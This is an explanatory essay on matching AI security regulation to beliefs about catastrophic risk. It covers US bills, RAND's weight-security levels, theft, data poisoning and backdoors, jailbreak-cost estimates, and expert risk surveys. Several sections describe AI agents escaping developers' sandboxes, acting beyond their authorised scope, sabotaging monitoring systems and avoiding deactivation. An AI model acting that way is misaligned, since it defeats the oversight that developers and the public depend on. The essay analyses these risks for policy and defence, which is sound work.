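# How Strict Should AI Security Rules Be? Matching Regulation to Beliefs About Catastrophic Risk

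## The choice and the terms it uses

AI security regulation is the set of rules that require or encourage AI developers to protect their systems from theft, misuse and tampering. In the United States, many of these rules are still only proposals. Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, and federal policy has relied mainly on executive orders and companies' voluntary pledges.

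A member of Congress who wants to change this can choose from a wide range of drafts. The AI Cyber Defense Act of October 2026 is at the light end. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, write voluntary standards for protecting AI models, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. At the heavy end, a bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, argues for it as a way to prevent "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has shown lawmakers its own draft. Under that draft, according to CNA, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable,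 imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

Lieu's argument for a strong state power rests on a belief about how bad things could get. In 2025 seven researchers at RAND, an American non-profit research organisation, generalised this reasoning. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) ties the strictness of security rules to how much danger decision-makers see in the technology. People use several words in this claim differently, and those disagreements matter.

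### Frontier AI and its weights

Frontier AI means AI models that match or exceed the most capable models existing when their developers build them. A model can fall behind the frontier without changing when someone else builds a better one. Mitch and colleagues use this comparison to identify frontier developers, and add that the systems pose elevated risks if someone steals, misuses or compromises them.

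Other authors define frontier models by the danger they could pose. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) define a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. Their examples include letting a non-expert make a new biological weapon, and evading human control. They concede that the definition is too imprecise for regulatory use. Another drawback is that the term already includes the belief that these models could be dangerous, which a legislator is supposed to examine.

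A third approach goes by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) defines frontier models as those that use the most training compute yet and may also pose significant risks to national security. A regulator can count operations before anyone knows what the finished model can do. But Anderljung and colleagues point out that good data and new algorithms can also produce state-of-the-art performance, so a compute threshold can miss models it should catch. For somebody who has yet to judge the danger, the plain comparison of capabilities seems the best of the three approaches, because it identifies whom a rule would cover without assuming how dangerous their models are.

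Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which RAND describes as the variables that encode the core intelligence of an AI. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines, outside the developer's supervision, which is why so much of the debate about security concerns the weights. RAND's researchers considered attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations, and methods ranging from tricking an employee to a military takeover. They also created a five-level scale of protection, SL1 to SL5, based on the strength of the attacker.

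Outsiders can extract valuable capabilities from an advanced model without copying its weights. The AI Cyber Defense Act deals with these "distillation attacks", which a rule covering only the weight files would not address.

### Security, safety and compliance

AI security means protecting an AI system and its developer's infrastructure from theft, misuse, tampering and unauthorised access, including access by the system itself. CNA attributes the attention that AI security received in 2026 to incidents in which AI agents (software that acts without constant human supervision) escaped their developers' control.

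The safety of a model's behaviour is separate from its security. Anderljung and colleagues propose safety standards under which developers would assess a model's risks before release, have outside experts examine its behaviour, use the results to decide whether and how to release it, and keep monitoring it afterwards. A company that did all of this well could still lose the weights to a spy, and perfectly secure servers would not stop it from selling a model that helps a customer design a weapon. Safety and security overlap on misuse, because a company has to control both what its model will do and who can access it.

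Legislative titles do not reflect the distinction. The American AI Security Act, a House bill of November 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their models before release. Reviewers would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or assist with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. They would mainly examine what a model can do, whereas the security of its weights depends on how well the company guards them.

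A compliance regime sets security requirements, checks that firms meet them and imposes consequences when they do not. Mitch and colleagues add a fourth element, a body with the authority, money and expertise to carry out these three functions. A public body sets and enforces the requirements in a government-led regime, while a body made up of the firms does so in an industry-led one. In a public-private framework, government and companies cooperate voluntarily, for instance by sharing intelligence about hackers. It sets no binding standards, so each company decides how much to do.

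### What RAND claimed

The claim is that government-led compliance regimes and strict security standards "may be warranted" if decision-makers believe that frontier AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm to society. A more measured view of the risks may justify something less burdensome, such as an industry-led scheme or a voluntary public-private partnership.

This cautious sentence leaves open how probable the harm must be before the conclusion follows, since "could eventually" expresses only a possibility. It also leaves open how large a catastrophe is. In their introduction, Mitch and colleagues compare the risks they have in mind to those of the nuclear industry, while Anthropic's draft would let the government act over a threat to 51 people. Two legislators could both believe in "catastrophic harm" and be thinking of events that differ in size by several orders of magnitude.

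The strength of the conclusion also shifts. Strict rules "may be warranted" in the summary, "may be justified" in the introduction and "may be necessary" in the final chapter. The first two wordings mean that someone who believes in catastrophic risk would have good reason to regulate strictly. The third suggests that lighter rules would not be enough, a claim that needs evidence that they protect less well.

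Mitch and colleagues say that the choice should depend primarily on the rationale for the regime, the perceived level of risk, and how far market incentives are enough to deal with that risk. Regulation might aim to prevent a catastrophe, to protect the integrity of models that the government itself uses, for example to analyse intelligence, or to stop competition between laboratories from weakening their security. A legislator who thinks catastrophe far-fetched could therefore still want a government-led regime for models that handle state secrets. Conversely, a legislator who fears catastrophe but is confident that companies will guard against it for their own reasons has little need for a new rule. So on RAND's account, belief in catastrophe is neither required for government-led rules nor enough to justify them. The conditional is shorthand for the case in which the rationale is preventing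 catastrophe and market incentives are not enough.

Mitch and colleagues let perceptions of catastrophic risk decide how strict the rules should be because frontier AI, unlike nuclear energy or electric power, offers little precedent for a company's security lapse causing great harm to society. The incidents of 2026 give legislators more evidence than the RAND team had, though an agent escaping its developer's control is still some way short of a catastrophe. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, similarly compares governance proposals by the assumptions they share, to help policymakers act now while keeping later options open.

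### How RAND reached it

The RAND team studied American compliance regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals, health care and payment cards (seven by its own count, although its overview lists eight). It also conducted 17 interviews between January and March 2025 with people from the federal government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, and reviewed academic, government and industry literature.

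These sources are mostly about how to build a regime. The published interview questions cover which protective measures laboratories find hardest, what help the government could give, and whether a bigger government role would be valuable. None addresses how likely a catastrophe is, or how likely it would have to be to justify a mandate. The case studies are more relevant, since they show that the federal government has tended to take the lead where a security failure would endanger the public or national security. This pattern of past government action gives some support to the idea that belief in catastrophe leads to government control, but much less to the idea that it should.

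Mitch and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They spoke to relatively few current employees of AI laboratories, and some federal experts were reluctant to take part because a new administration was just arriving. The cases are nearly all American, and some of their features may reflect political bargains more than deliberate design. The most serious limit is that there is too little public data on how secure the regulated firms are for the team to say which approach gives the best security. Without that evidence, it is hard to see how strict government-led rules could be shown to be "necessary", though they could still be called "warranted" as a judgement about which risks to take.

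Another reason for care is that someone can accept that the danger is grave and still doubt that the proposed laws would reduce it. In a later RAND study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts about 11 categories of legal and policy measures in three rounds of questions. Although the questions concerned catastrophic harm throughout, the experts showed only limited optimism about how feasible the measures were.

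### Three choices inside "strictness"

"Strict" can describe how demanding a standard is, who sets and enforces it, or whether firms must obey it. In practice, a standard can be strict in one of these senses and not the others, though people tend to picture all three together, as a tough rule that a government agency imposes on everyone.

Standards differ in how much protection they demand. FedRAMP, the programme through which American federal agencies approve cloud services, has low, moderate and high tiers, with heavier obligations where a breach would do more damage. The government backs every tier, and providers join only if they want federal business, so the tiers differ only in the level of protection. This level is also separate from how much detail a rule contains. A prescriptive standard specifies which measures a firm must take and how, while an outcome-based standard specifies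 the result and lets the firm choose the method. For example, a rule to "keep the most capable foreign intelligence services away from the weights" prescribes no method but would be extremely hard to satisfy.

Either a government agency or industry can write a voluntary standard. The AI Cyber Defense Act would give the task to NIST, a government agency. So far, companies have written their own. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve of the twenty companies that had agreed to publish frontier safety policies had done so by December 2025. Standards written by industry can also be detailed. The payment card industry's own council wrote the standard that protects card data, which specifies controls on network access and particular testing protocols.

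The third choice is whether a standard is legally binding, and the American electricity grid has had both kinds. For years an industry body called NERC ran a voluntary regime for the grid's reliability and security, and some companies did not fully comply. NERC asked for legal backing, and the Energy Policy Act of 2005 gave it the power to penalise companies that broke the standards. Federal regulators began to help approve and enforce the standards, while an industry body continued to develop them. The same choice arises in AI policy. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 provides for developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a new model, and it rules out mandatory licensing. According to MeriTalk, the American AI Security Act would require a 30-day review, which could be extended by another 30 days.

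RAND's conditional pairs "government-led" with "strict" but doesn't address whether the rules would be binding. One of the government-led designs in the same study would cover only developers who choose to sell to federal agencies, so a legislator who feared catastrophe could vote for it and place no obligation on the laboratory that worried them most. The same legislator might instead favour the grid's arrangement, in which industry engineers draft the standard and the state enforces it, because officials may lack the expertise to keep up with the technology. Fear of catastrophe is a fairly direct reason to demand protection, but it is less useful for deciding who should write the rules.

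The natural order for these questions starts with the danger. A foreign state stealing a model's weights is a different problem from an agent breaking out of its developer's network, and which one a legislator wants to prevent affects what protection is worth requiring. The next question is how likely a catastrophe is, on which informed people disagree. Even a likely danger calls for no new rule if companies would guard against it anyway, so a legislator should check this before calculating how much regulatory cost the remaining risk can justify. The record of other industries then helps in choosing a design for the rule. Because the beliefs behind that design may be wrong, the rule needs a way to tighten or loosen as evidence comes in. The last step is to compare the rule with existing law, some of which may rest on different beliefs about the danger.

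## Naming the danger and the protection it calls for

A legislator who believes that AI could be catastrophic still has to decide what a security rule should make companies protect, and from whom. Under Ted Lieu's proposed shutdown power, for example, a government order could stop a model on its developer's servers, but if thieves had already copied the weights to machines abroad, the copy would keep running.

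A catastrophe could happen in at least four ways. A criminal group or foreign state could steal a model's weights, an insider or outsider could tamper with the model, a customer could misuse it through ordinary access, or the model could act outside the scope its developer authorised. A measure that stops one of these can be useless against another.

### Theft of the weights

A theft begins with a foothold, such as a phishing email, a software flaw unknown to its maker, or a bribed employee. The thief then works towards the machines that hold the weights and copies the weights out. Using the stolen weights is fairly easy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND report that introduced the SL1 to SL5 scale, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs and needs only the model's architecture,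 which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. The report estimated the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). The thief could also strip out the safeguards and redistribute the unrestricted model at scale. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, gives this danger as a reason for protecting weights in hardware.

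A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a company can slow a theft by capping how fast data leaves the machines that store them. At one megabyte per second, stealing a single terabyte would take more than eleven days. The company can also keep fewer copies, give fewer people access, and make staff work through an interface that lets them use the weights without copying them. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't help, because a thief who has the weights can undo that training.

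A cap on outgoing data also does not protect some of the techniques and know-how behind better models, because an employee could pass them on in a brief conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with this kind of knowledge.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of stolen model weights as of December 2025. But Nevo and colleagues, citing news reports about Meta and Mistral, count one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. This short record is only mildly reassuring, because most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. Many national security experts told the RAND team that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

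### Tampering

An attacker can tamper with a model without stealing it. They might slip poisoned examples into the training data, alter the training software or persuade an engineer to edit the weights. The developer could then release a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the attacker supplies a trigger.

A cap on outgoing data does not prevent sabotage, because a saboteur does not need to take anything large out. *Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay by a member of the AI safety group Apollo Research, argues that incoming data is much harder to restrict, since developers need large amounts of it for training. The author thinks that once companies have reasonable security, sabotage will be much easier than theft. A saboteur might corrupt the AI system that a developer uses to watch over a more powerful one. This is one researcher's judgement, and the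 author also expects adversaries to be less interested in sabotage than in theft.

A company can help protect its systems against tampering by comparing them regularly with a known good copy, running only code that it has tested and signed, and requiring two people to approve sensitive changes. Screening the training data is harder. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, would have developers isolate outside data until automated checks and human reviewers had cleared it. But the draft acknowledges that the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. A legislator who mainly fears tampering therefore has good reason to fund research alongside any rule, because the rule would require protection that nobody yet knows how to provide in full.

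### Misuse by customers

Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon can open an account and, if the model refuses, try a jailbreak, a technique for getting past the safeguards. Guarding the weights doesn't prevent this, so the developer has to rely on training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring its reasoning before it answers.

These safeguards vary a great deal between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published in July 2026 by the non-profit FAR.AI, compares four leading models. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their components, recombined them automatically and ran several hundred thousand prompts. It then estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical or cyber attacks. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was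 enough to find an attack that worked across every domain tested. Finding a universal jailbreak for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. FAR.AI found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

The prices assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tools, so someone with expertise could probably spend less. The gap between models matters more than the exact figures, because an attacker can choose which model to try. A demanding standard for the most careful companies would do little if an attacker could go to a careless one, so this danger calls for a minimum standard that covers every capable model.

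### A model that exceeds its authority

An AI agent starts out inside its developer's defences, as did those that escaped their developers' control in 2026. The developer gives it a task, some tools and access to part of the network. The agent might pursue the task in ways nobody authorised, find a flaw in its sandbox (an isolated environment for running software) and reach other systems. From there it could damage those systems, sabotage research or copy its weights elsewhere.

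Many of the defences against a misaligned model, one whose aims conflict with its developer's, are the same as those against a dishonest employee, including narrow permissions, isolated networks, close monitoring and limits on outgoing data. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a distinct kind of insider. They say that defences against foreign states overlap substantially with those needed to contain it, but their draft doesn't yet include any measures specific to it. Background checks and armed guards, which matter a lot against human spies, would contribute little. Isolation also has limits, since an agent that works on the open internet can't be cut off from it. Lieu's shutdown power makes more sense for this danger, provided that someone notices in time and the model is still on machines the developer controls.

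### RAND's attackers and security levels

Nevo and colleagues studied only theft of the weights. They interviewed 32 experts from national security, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere, and listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights. For most of these, they found evidence of successful use on a real system.

The experts then estimated how likely five classes of attacker would be to succeed with each method against an average technology company with basic security. They gave an amateur a 40 to 60 per cent chance of exploiting software that the company has failed to update. They put the chance of getting a spy hired at no more than 20 per cent for a crime syndicate, 40 to 60 per cent for a standard state operation, and over 80 per cent for a state's top-priority operation. Success means getting closer to the weights, and stealing them may take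 several more steps. The figures are rough averages of opinion, and the experts disagreed more about states than about lesser attackers.

Each security level corresponds to one class of attacker and includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, regular software updates, access logs |
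| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Encrypted weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Copy-resistant interfaces, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
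| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on output, chips that protect weights while in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The kind of attacker a company plans for changes what it has to do, as well as how much. The RAND team counts between eight and about a dozen of the methods as feasible for states but probably not for anyone else. A company worried only about criminals could reasonably ignore them.

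Even SL5 does not guarantee security. Nevo and colleagues define the lower levels as systems that can "likely" thwart their attackers, but SL5 as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations. In 2024, they wrote that reaching SL5 was not yet possible. Their experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

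For this reason, copying the levels straight into law would be risky, and the RAND team said the levels were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. NIST (2026) nevertheless put both the SL5 draft and a RAND standard for SL3 on the agenda of a July workshop. It has also released a draft analysis of security in AI data centres, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

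### What developers have reached, and what SL5 would cost

Companies' published frameworks mostly describe what they intend to do, which is weaker evidence than an outside test of their defences. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard, which is meant to make the company highly protected against model weight theft by most attackers. These attackers include organised criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The standard is closest to SL3, and Anthropic said it expected to need a higher one to keep out state-level thieves.

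Other companies had promised less. In the proposal *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, lead author of the 2024 report, writes that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had made no commitment to concrete security measures even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. These criticisms apply to the 2025 frameworks, and the companies may have strengthened them since.

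The most detailed work on SL5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the 2026 draft standard. Its members include security engineers from AI companies and specialists from government. The group wants companies to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Under the draft, a company would develop its models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Systems that handle the weights directly would sit in "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Large transfers between enclaves would require encrypted physical media, which may make training one model across several sites infeasible.

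Some of what the draft requires doesn't exist yet or lies outside companies' control. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial chips still fall short, partly because their makers' threat models exclude physical attacks. They also don't know whether private employers can vet staff well enough without government help or new legal authority. So fear of foreign spies is a direct reason for the state to be involved, though the most useful thing it could do might be to help vet staff, which doesn't require regulating anyone.

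Nevo says full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars but gives no breakdown. The proposal is to begin with small pilot facilities and develop the security tools early, without requiring companies to use them all at once. The United States could then tighten security quickly if models became strategically important.

Strict security also slows research. *Implications of the AI security gap* describes researchers waiting for approval to run experiments, losing access to colleagues' results and being unable to use the newest models freely in their work. Safety research might suffer most, because much of it involves experiments on the most capable models, and strict security limits how many people can use them. The paper still considers this a minimal sacrifice for a company whose technology might cause extreme harm. It does not measure the slowdown, so it is hard to say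 how large the sacrifice would be.

Building the option first would postpone much of this cost until the danger looked real. But the essay argues that a security culture takes a long time to establish, and that staff would overwhelm a new system with requests for exceptions. If so, a company with the right hardware might still struggle to change its working habits in six months.

### What current models can do

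The case for any of these measures depends partly on what an attacker would gain from the model. For biological weapons, the results of the largest public randomised trial are fairly reassuring about beginners. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to work with or without large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots). The participants attempted five laboratory tasks modelled on reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their analysis plan before learning who was in which group, and independent adjudicators helped with the assessment.

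Among participants, 5.2 per cent of those with access to the models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly four people compared with five. The trial therefore provides no evidence that the models helped beginners complete the sequence, but so few people finished that it can't rule out a modest effect in either direction. It also used models from mid-2025, which newer ones have overtaken, and it can't show what a trained biologist could do with a stolen model and no safeguards.

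The evidence on hacking is more worrying. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take humans an estimated 20 hours. The first model it tested completed the attack in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

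AISI reported in May that a newer version of the same model succeeded in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which no model had managed before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten. The simulated networks were small and had nobody defending them, and the models started with access, so the results don't show that a model could break into a well-guarded AI company. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, partly because GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. That similarity could equally mean that two companies now have the capability.

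If the trend continues, the security levels could become less reliable. RAND defines its attacker classes by people, time and money, and an amateur whose software can do 20 hours of expert work no longer fits that description. Defences that met SL2 in 2024 might stop fewer attackers now. However, the biology trial gives little reason to think that beginners had moved up a class by mid-2025.

### What openly released models change

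Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and Nevo and colleagues point out that there is then no value in guarding particular copies. Open models also limit what a company gains by guarding a closed one. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put open models about four months behind the frontier. If that is right, perfect secrecy delays an attacker by about four months, after which they can download a model comparable to the one they failed to steal.

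The delay could be longer for particular dangers, since the lag in biology or hacking may be larger than the average, and open developers might withhold a model they considered dangerous. It could be shorter if security were poor. *Implications of the AI security gap* predicts that several rivals will be less than a year behind the leader, probably with help from stolen models, data and ideas.

A few months' delay may still help defenders a great deal. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic launched an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software when it announced Mythos Preview. The longer attackers lack access to such a model, the more flaws defenders can find and fix first. A four-month delay would probably help less against a biological weapon, because vaccines and stockpiles take longer to prepare than a software patch.

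The danger also depends on how many groups steal a model. A leading state that stole one might keep it to itself, since it wouldn't want terrorists to have it either. SL3 or SL4 could therefore prevent some catastrophes even if the most capable spies could still steal the model.

Open models also weaken the case for customer safeguards, since a customer whom one company refuses can eventually download a comparable model and remove its safeguards. But open models don't reduce the danger from tampering or from a model that exceeds its authority. An electricity company that relies on a sabotaged model is still in danger even if a sound one is available elsewhere. A legislator who fears sabotage of important systems therefore has a reason for strict security that still applies after four months.

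The table below matches each danger to a level of protection. RAND designed its levels to prevent theft, so the match is only approximate for the other dangers.

| Danger | Attacker | Level that fits | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by criminals or employees | Crime syndicate or insider | SL3 | Theft by states; know-how that people carry in their heads |
| Theft by a foreign state | State intelligence service | SL4, or SL5 if the model is a top-priority target | Comparable open models, after a delay |
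| Tampering | Insider, criminal group or state | SL3 to SL5, depending on the attacker, plus screening of outside data | Poisoned data that the screening misses |
| Misuse by a customer | Anyone with an account | None; needs safeguards on the model's behaviour | New jailbreaks, weaker rivals and open models |
| A model acting outside its authorised scope | The model itself | None designed for it; insider controls from SL3 and isolation from SL5 help | Agents that need internet access; measures specific to misaligned models |

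## How likely experts think a catastrophe is, and why they disagree

Most published estimates of catastrophic risk from AI concern human extinction, a far larger event than legislators usually have in mind when they write security rules. Witnesses still quote these estimates, which show how widely informed people disagree.

### What researchers and forecasters have estimated

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its methods *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the October 2023 round, in which 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues took part. Of these, 1,321 estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer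 was 5 per cent.

Other respondents saw a version that specified humans' inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and their median was 10 per cent. This is inconsistent with the lower median for the main question, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Many respondents were probably giving rough impressions, which a change in wording could easily shift. The main question also has no deadline. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that AI Impacts has kept its questions nearly identical from round to round. This makes the answers comparable over time but preserves these ambiguities.

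The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a prediction tournament from June to October 2022 that included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38 per cent. For a catastrophe that kills about 800 million people, the medians were 12 per cent among experts and 2.13 per cent among superforecasters. Experts were also more pessimistic than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and biological risks, but the gap was largest for AI.

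Some researchers at AI companies gave much higher figures in the autumn of 2026. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50 per cent, apparently without a time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These three people chose to speak, so their estimates are weak evidence of what researchers in general believe. Williams's figure is also conditional, so it is not a plain forecast.

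*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Kauk warns that the answers are not independent judgements and probably echo training data, including the published polls of experts. A legislator who treated them as further evidence would probably be counting the same expert opinions twice.

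### The chance of a large security failure

Extinction estimates can be very low even when the danger that a security rule addresses is high. If a group stole a model and used it to start an epidemic that killed two million people, someone who had forecast that humanity would survive would still be right. The reverse is also possible, because a developer could lose control of a powerful model that nobody had stolen or tampered with.

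The probability that matters for a security rule has two parts:

P(large harm through a security failure) = P(security failure) × P(large harm, given the failure)

The harm should count only if it would not have happened anyway, for example through a comparable open model. Participants in the AI Impacts survey and the FRI tournament estimated neither part. The deadlines also don't match, because a forecast for 2100 covers decades in which legislators could rewrite the rule many times.

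A survey of 272 AI experts in late 2025 comes closer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. Over three rounds, the experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk, each rating those within their expertise. They divided their probability among five levels of severity for 2025 to 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

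The experts gave cyberattacks and weapons a 21 per cent chance of causing harm at that level if companies and governments carried on as they were. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures, this fell to 12 per cent. The drop is encouraging for supporters of regulation, but Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the measures vague, so the experts may have pictured very different policies. Most of this danger also didn't have to involve a security failure. For example, an army could build autonomous weapons with a model it owned.

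One of the 24 risks was security vulnerabilities in AI systems. The experts thought every risk had at least a 5 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even with the pragmatic measures. That minimum is probably the closest thing to a published expert estimate of the danger a security rule would address.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on these figures. They are averages, which a few very worried people can pull up, and Saeri and colleagues describe them as a summary of beliefs, not calibrated frequencies. It is also a little suspicious that none of the 24 quite different risks fell below 5 per cent. People often struggle to express small probabilities, and a scale that puts $100 billion in losses in the same category as the end of democracy may have made this harder. Hurricane Katrina alone did more than $100 billion of damage. Still, the $100 billion threshold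 is a hundred times the damage at which Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model.

| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% (median) |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
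| AI experts, 2022 tournament | About 800 million deaths | 2100 | 12% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | About 800 million deaths | 2100 | 2.13% (median) |
| AI experts, 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm from cyberattacks and weapons | 2030 | 21% (mean) |

Estimates vary in large part because they refer to catastrophes of different sizes. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters in earlier tournaments were judging far deadlier catastrophes, to which they gave probabilities between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent for 2030.

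### Eight weeks of argument

But some of the disagreement is real, and the FRI tried to find out where it comes from. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a study from April and May 2023 that brought together 11 people sceptical that AI would cause extinction and 11 people concerned that it might. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts who had put the risk below 1 per cent in the 2022 tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well, and the team expected them to put the risk above 10 per cent.

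The participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. They read background material, argued in an online forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

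At the start, the median sceptic put the risk at 0.10 per cent and the median concerned participant at 25 per cent. Eight weeks later the figures were 0.12 and 20 per cent. Little of this small convergence came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because of how policymakers and the public had responded to AI after the release of GPT-4.

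The two groups then looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100. From about 250 ideas, the FRI chose 33 for quick forecasts and four for longer study. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the existential risk if it happened. The researchers could then calculate how much knowing the answer would narrow the disagreement on average.

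The most useful question was whether METR, or a group like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". In one pair of participants, a sceptic with the alias Blake put the existential risk at 0.2 per cent, and Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9 per cent. If METR found these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5 per cent and Blake would hardly move, widening the gap to about 30 points. If it did not, Yael would come down to 19.4 per cent, narrowing the gap to about 19 points. Both thought the second outcome more likely. The expected gap, with each outcome weighted by its probability, was only about one point smaller than the original 22.7, a reduction of roughly 5 per cent.

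Anyone's current estimate of a risk limits how much they can expect to change their mind, so small expected changes do not show that evidence hardly matters to these people. Somebody who puts a risk at 0.1 per cent cannot consistently see more than a 10 per cent chance of later putting it at 1 per cent. Surprising evidence could still move the sceptics a long way. If METR found the three abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1 per cent. It would rise to 1.3 per cent after two separate incidents in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people.

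The agents that escaped their developers' control in 2026 are evidence of this general kind. An escape from a sandbox would not be enough to settle the METR question, because the model must also gather resources and resist being switched off outside the laboratory.

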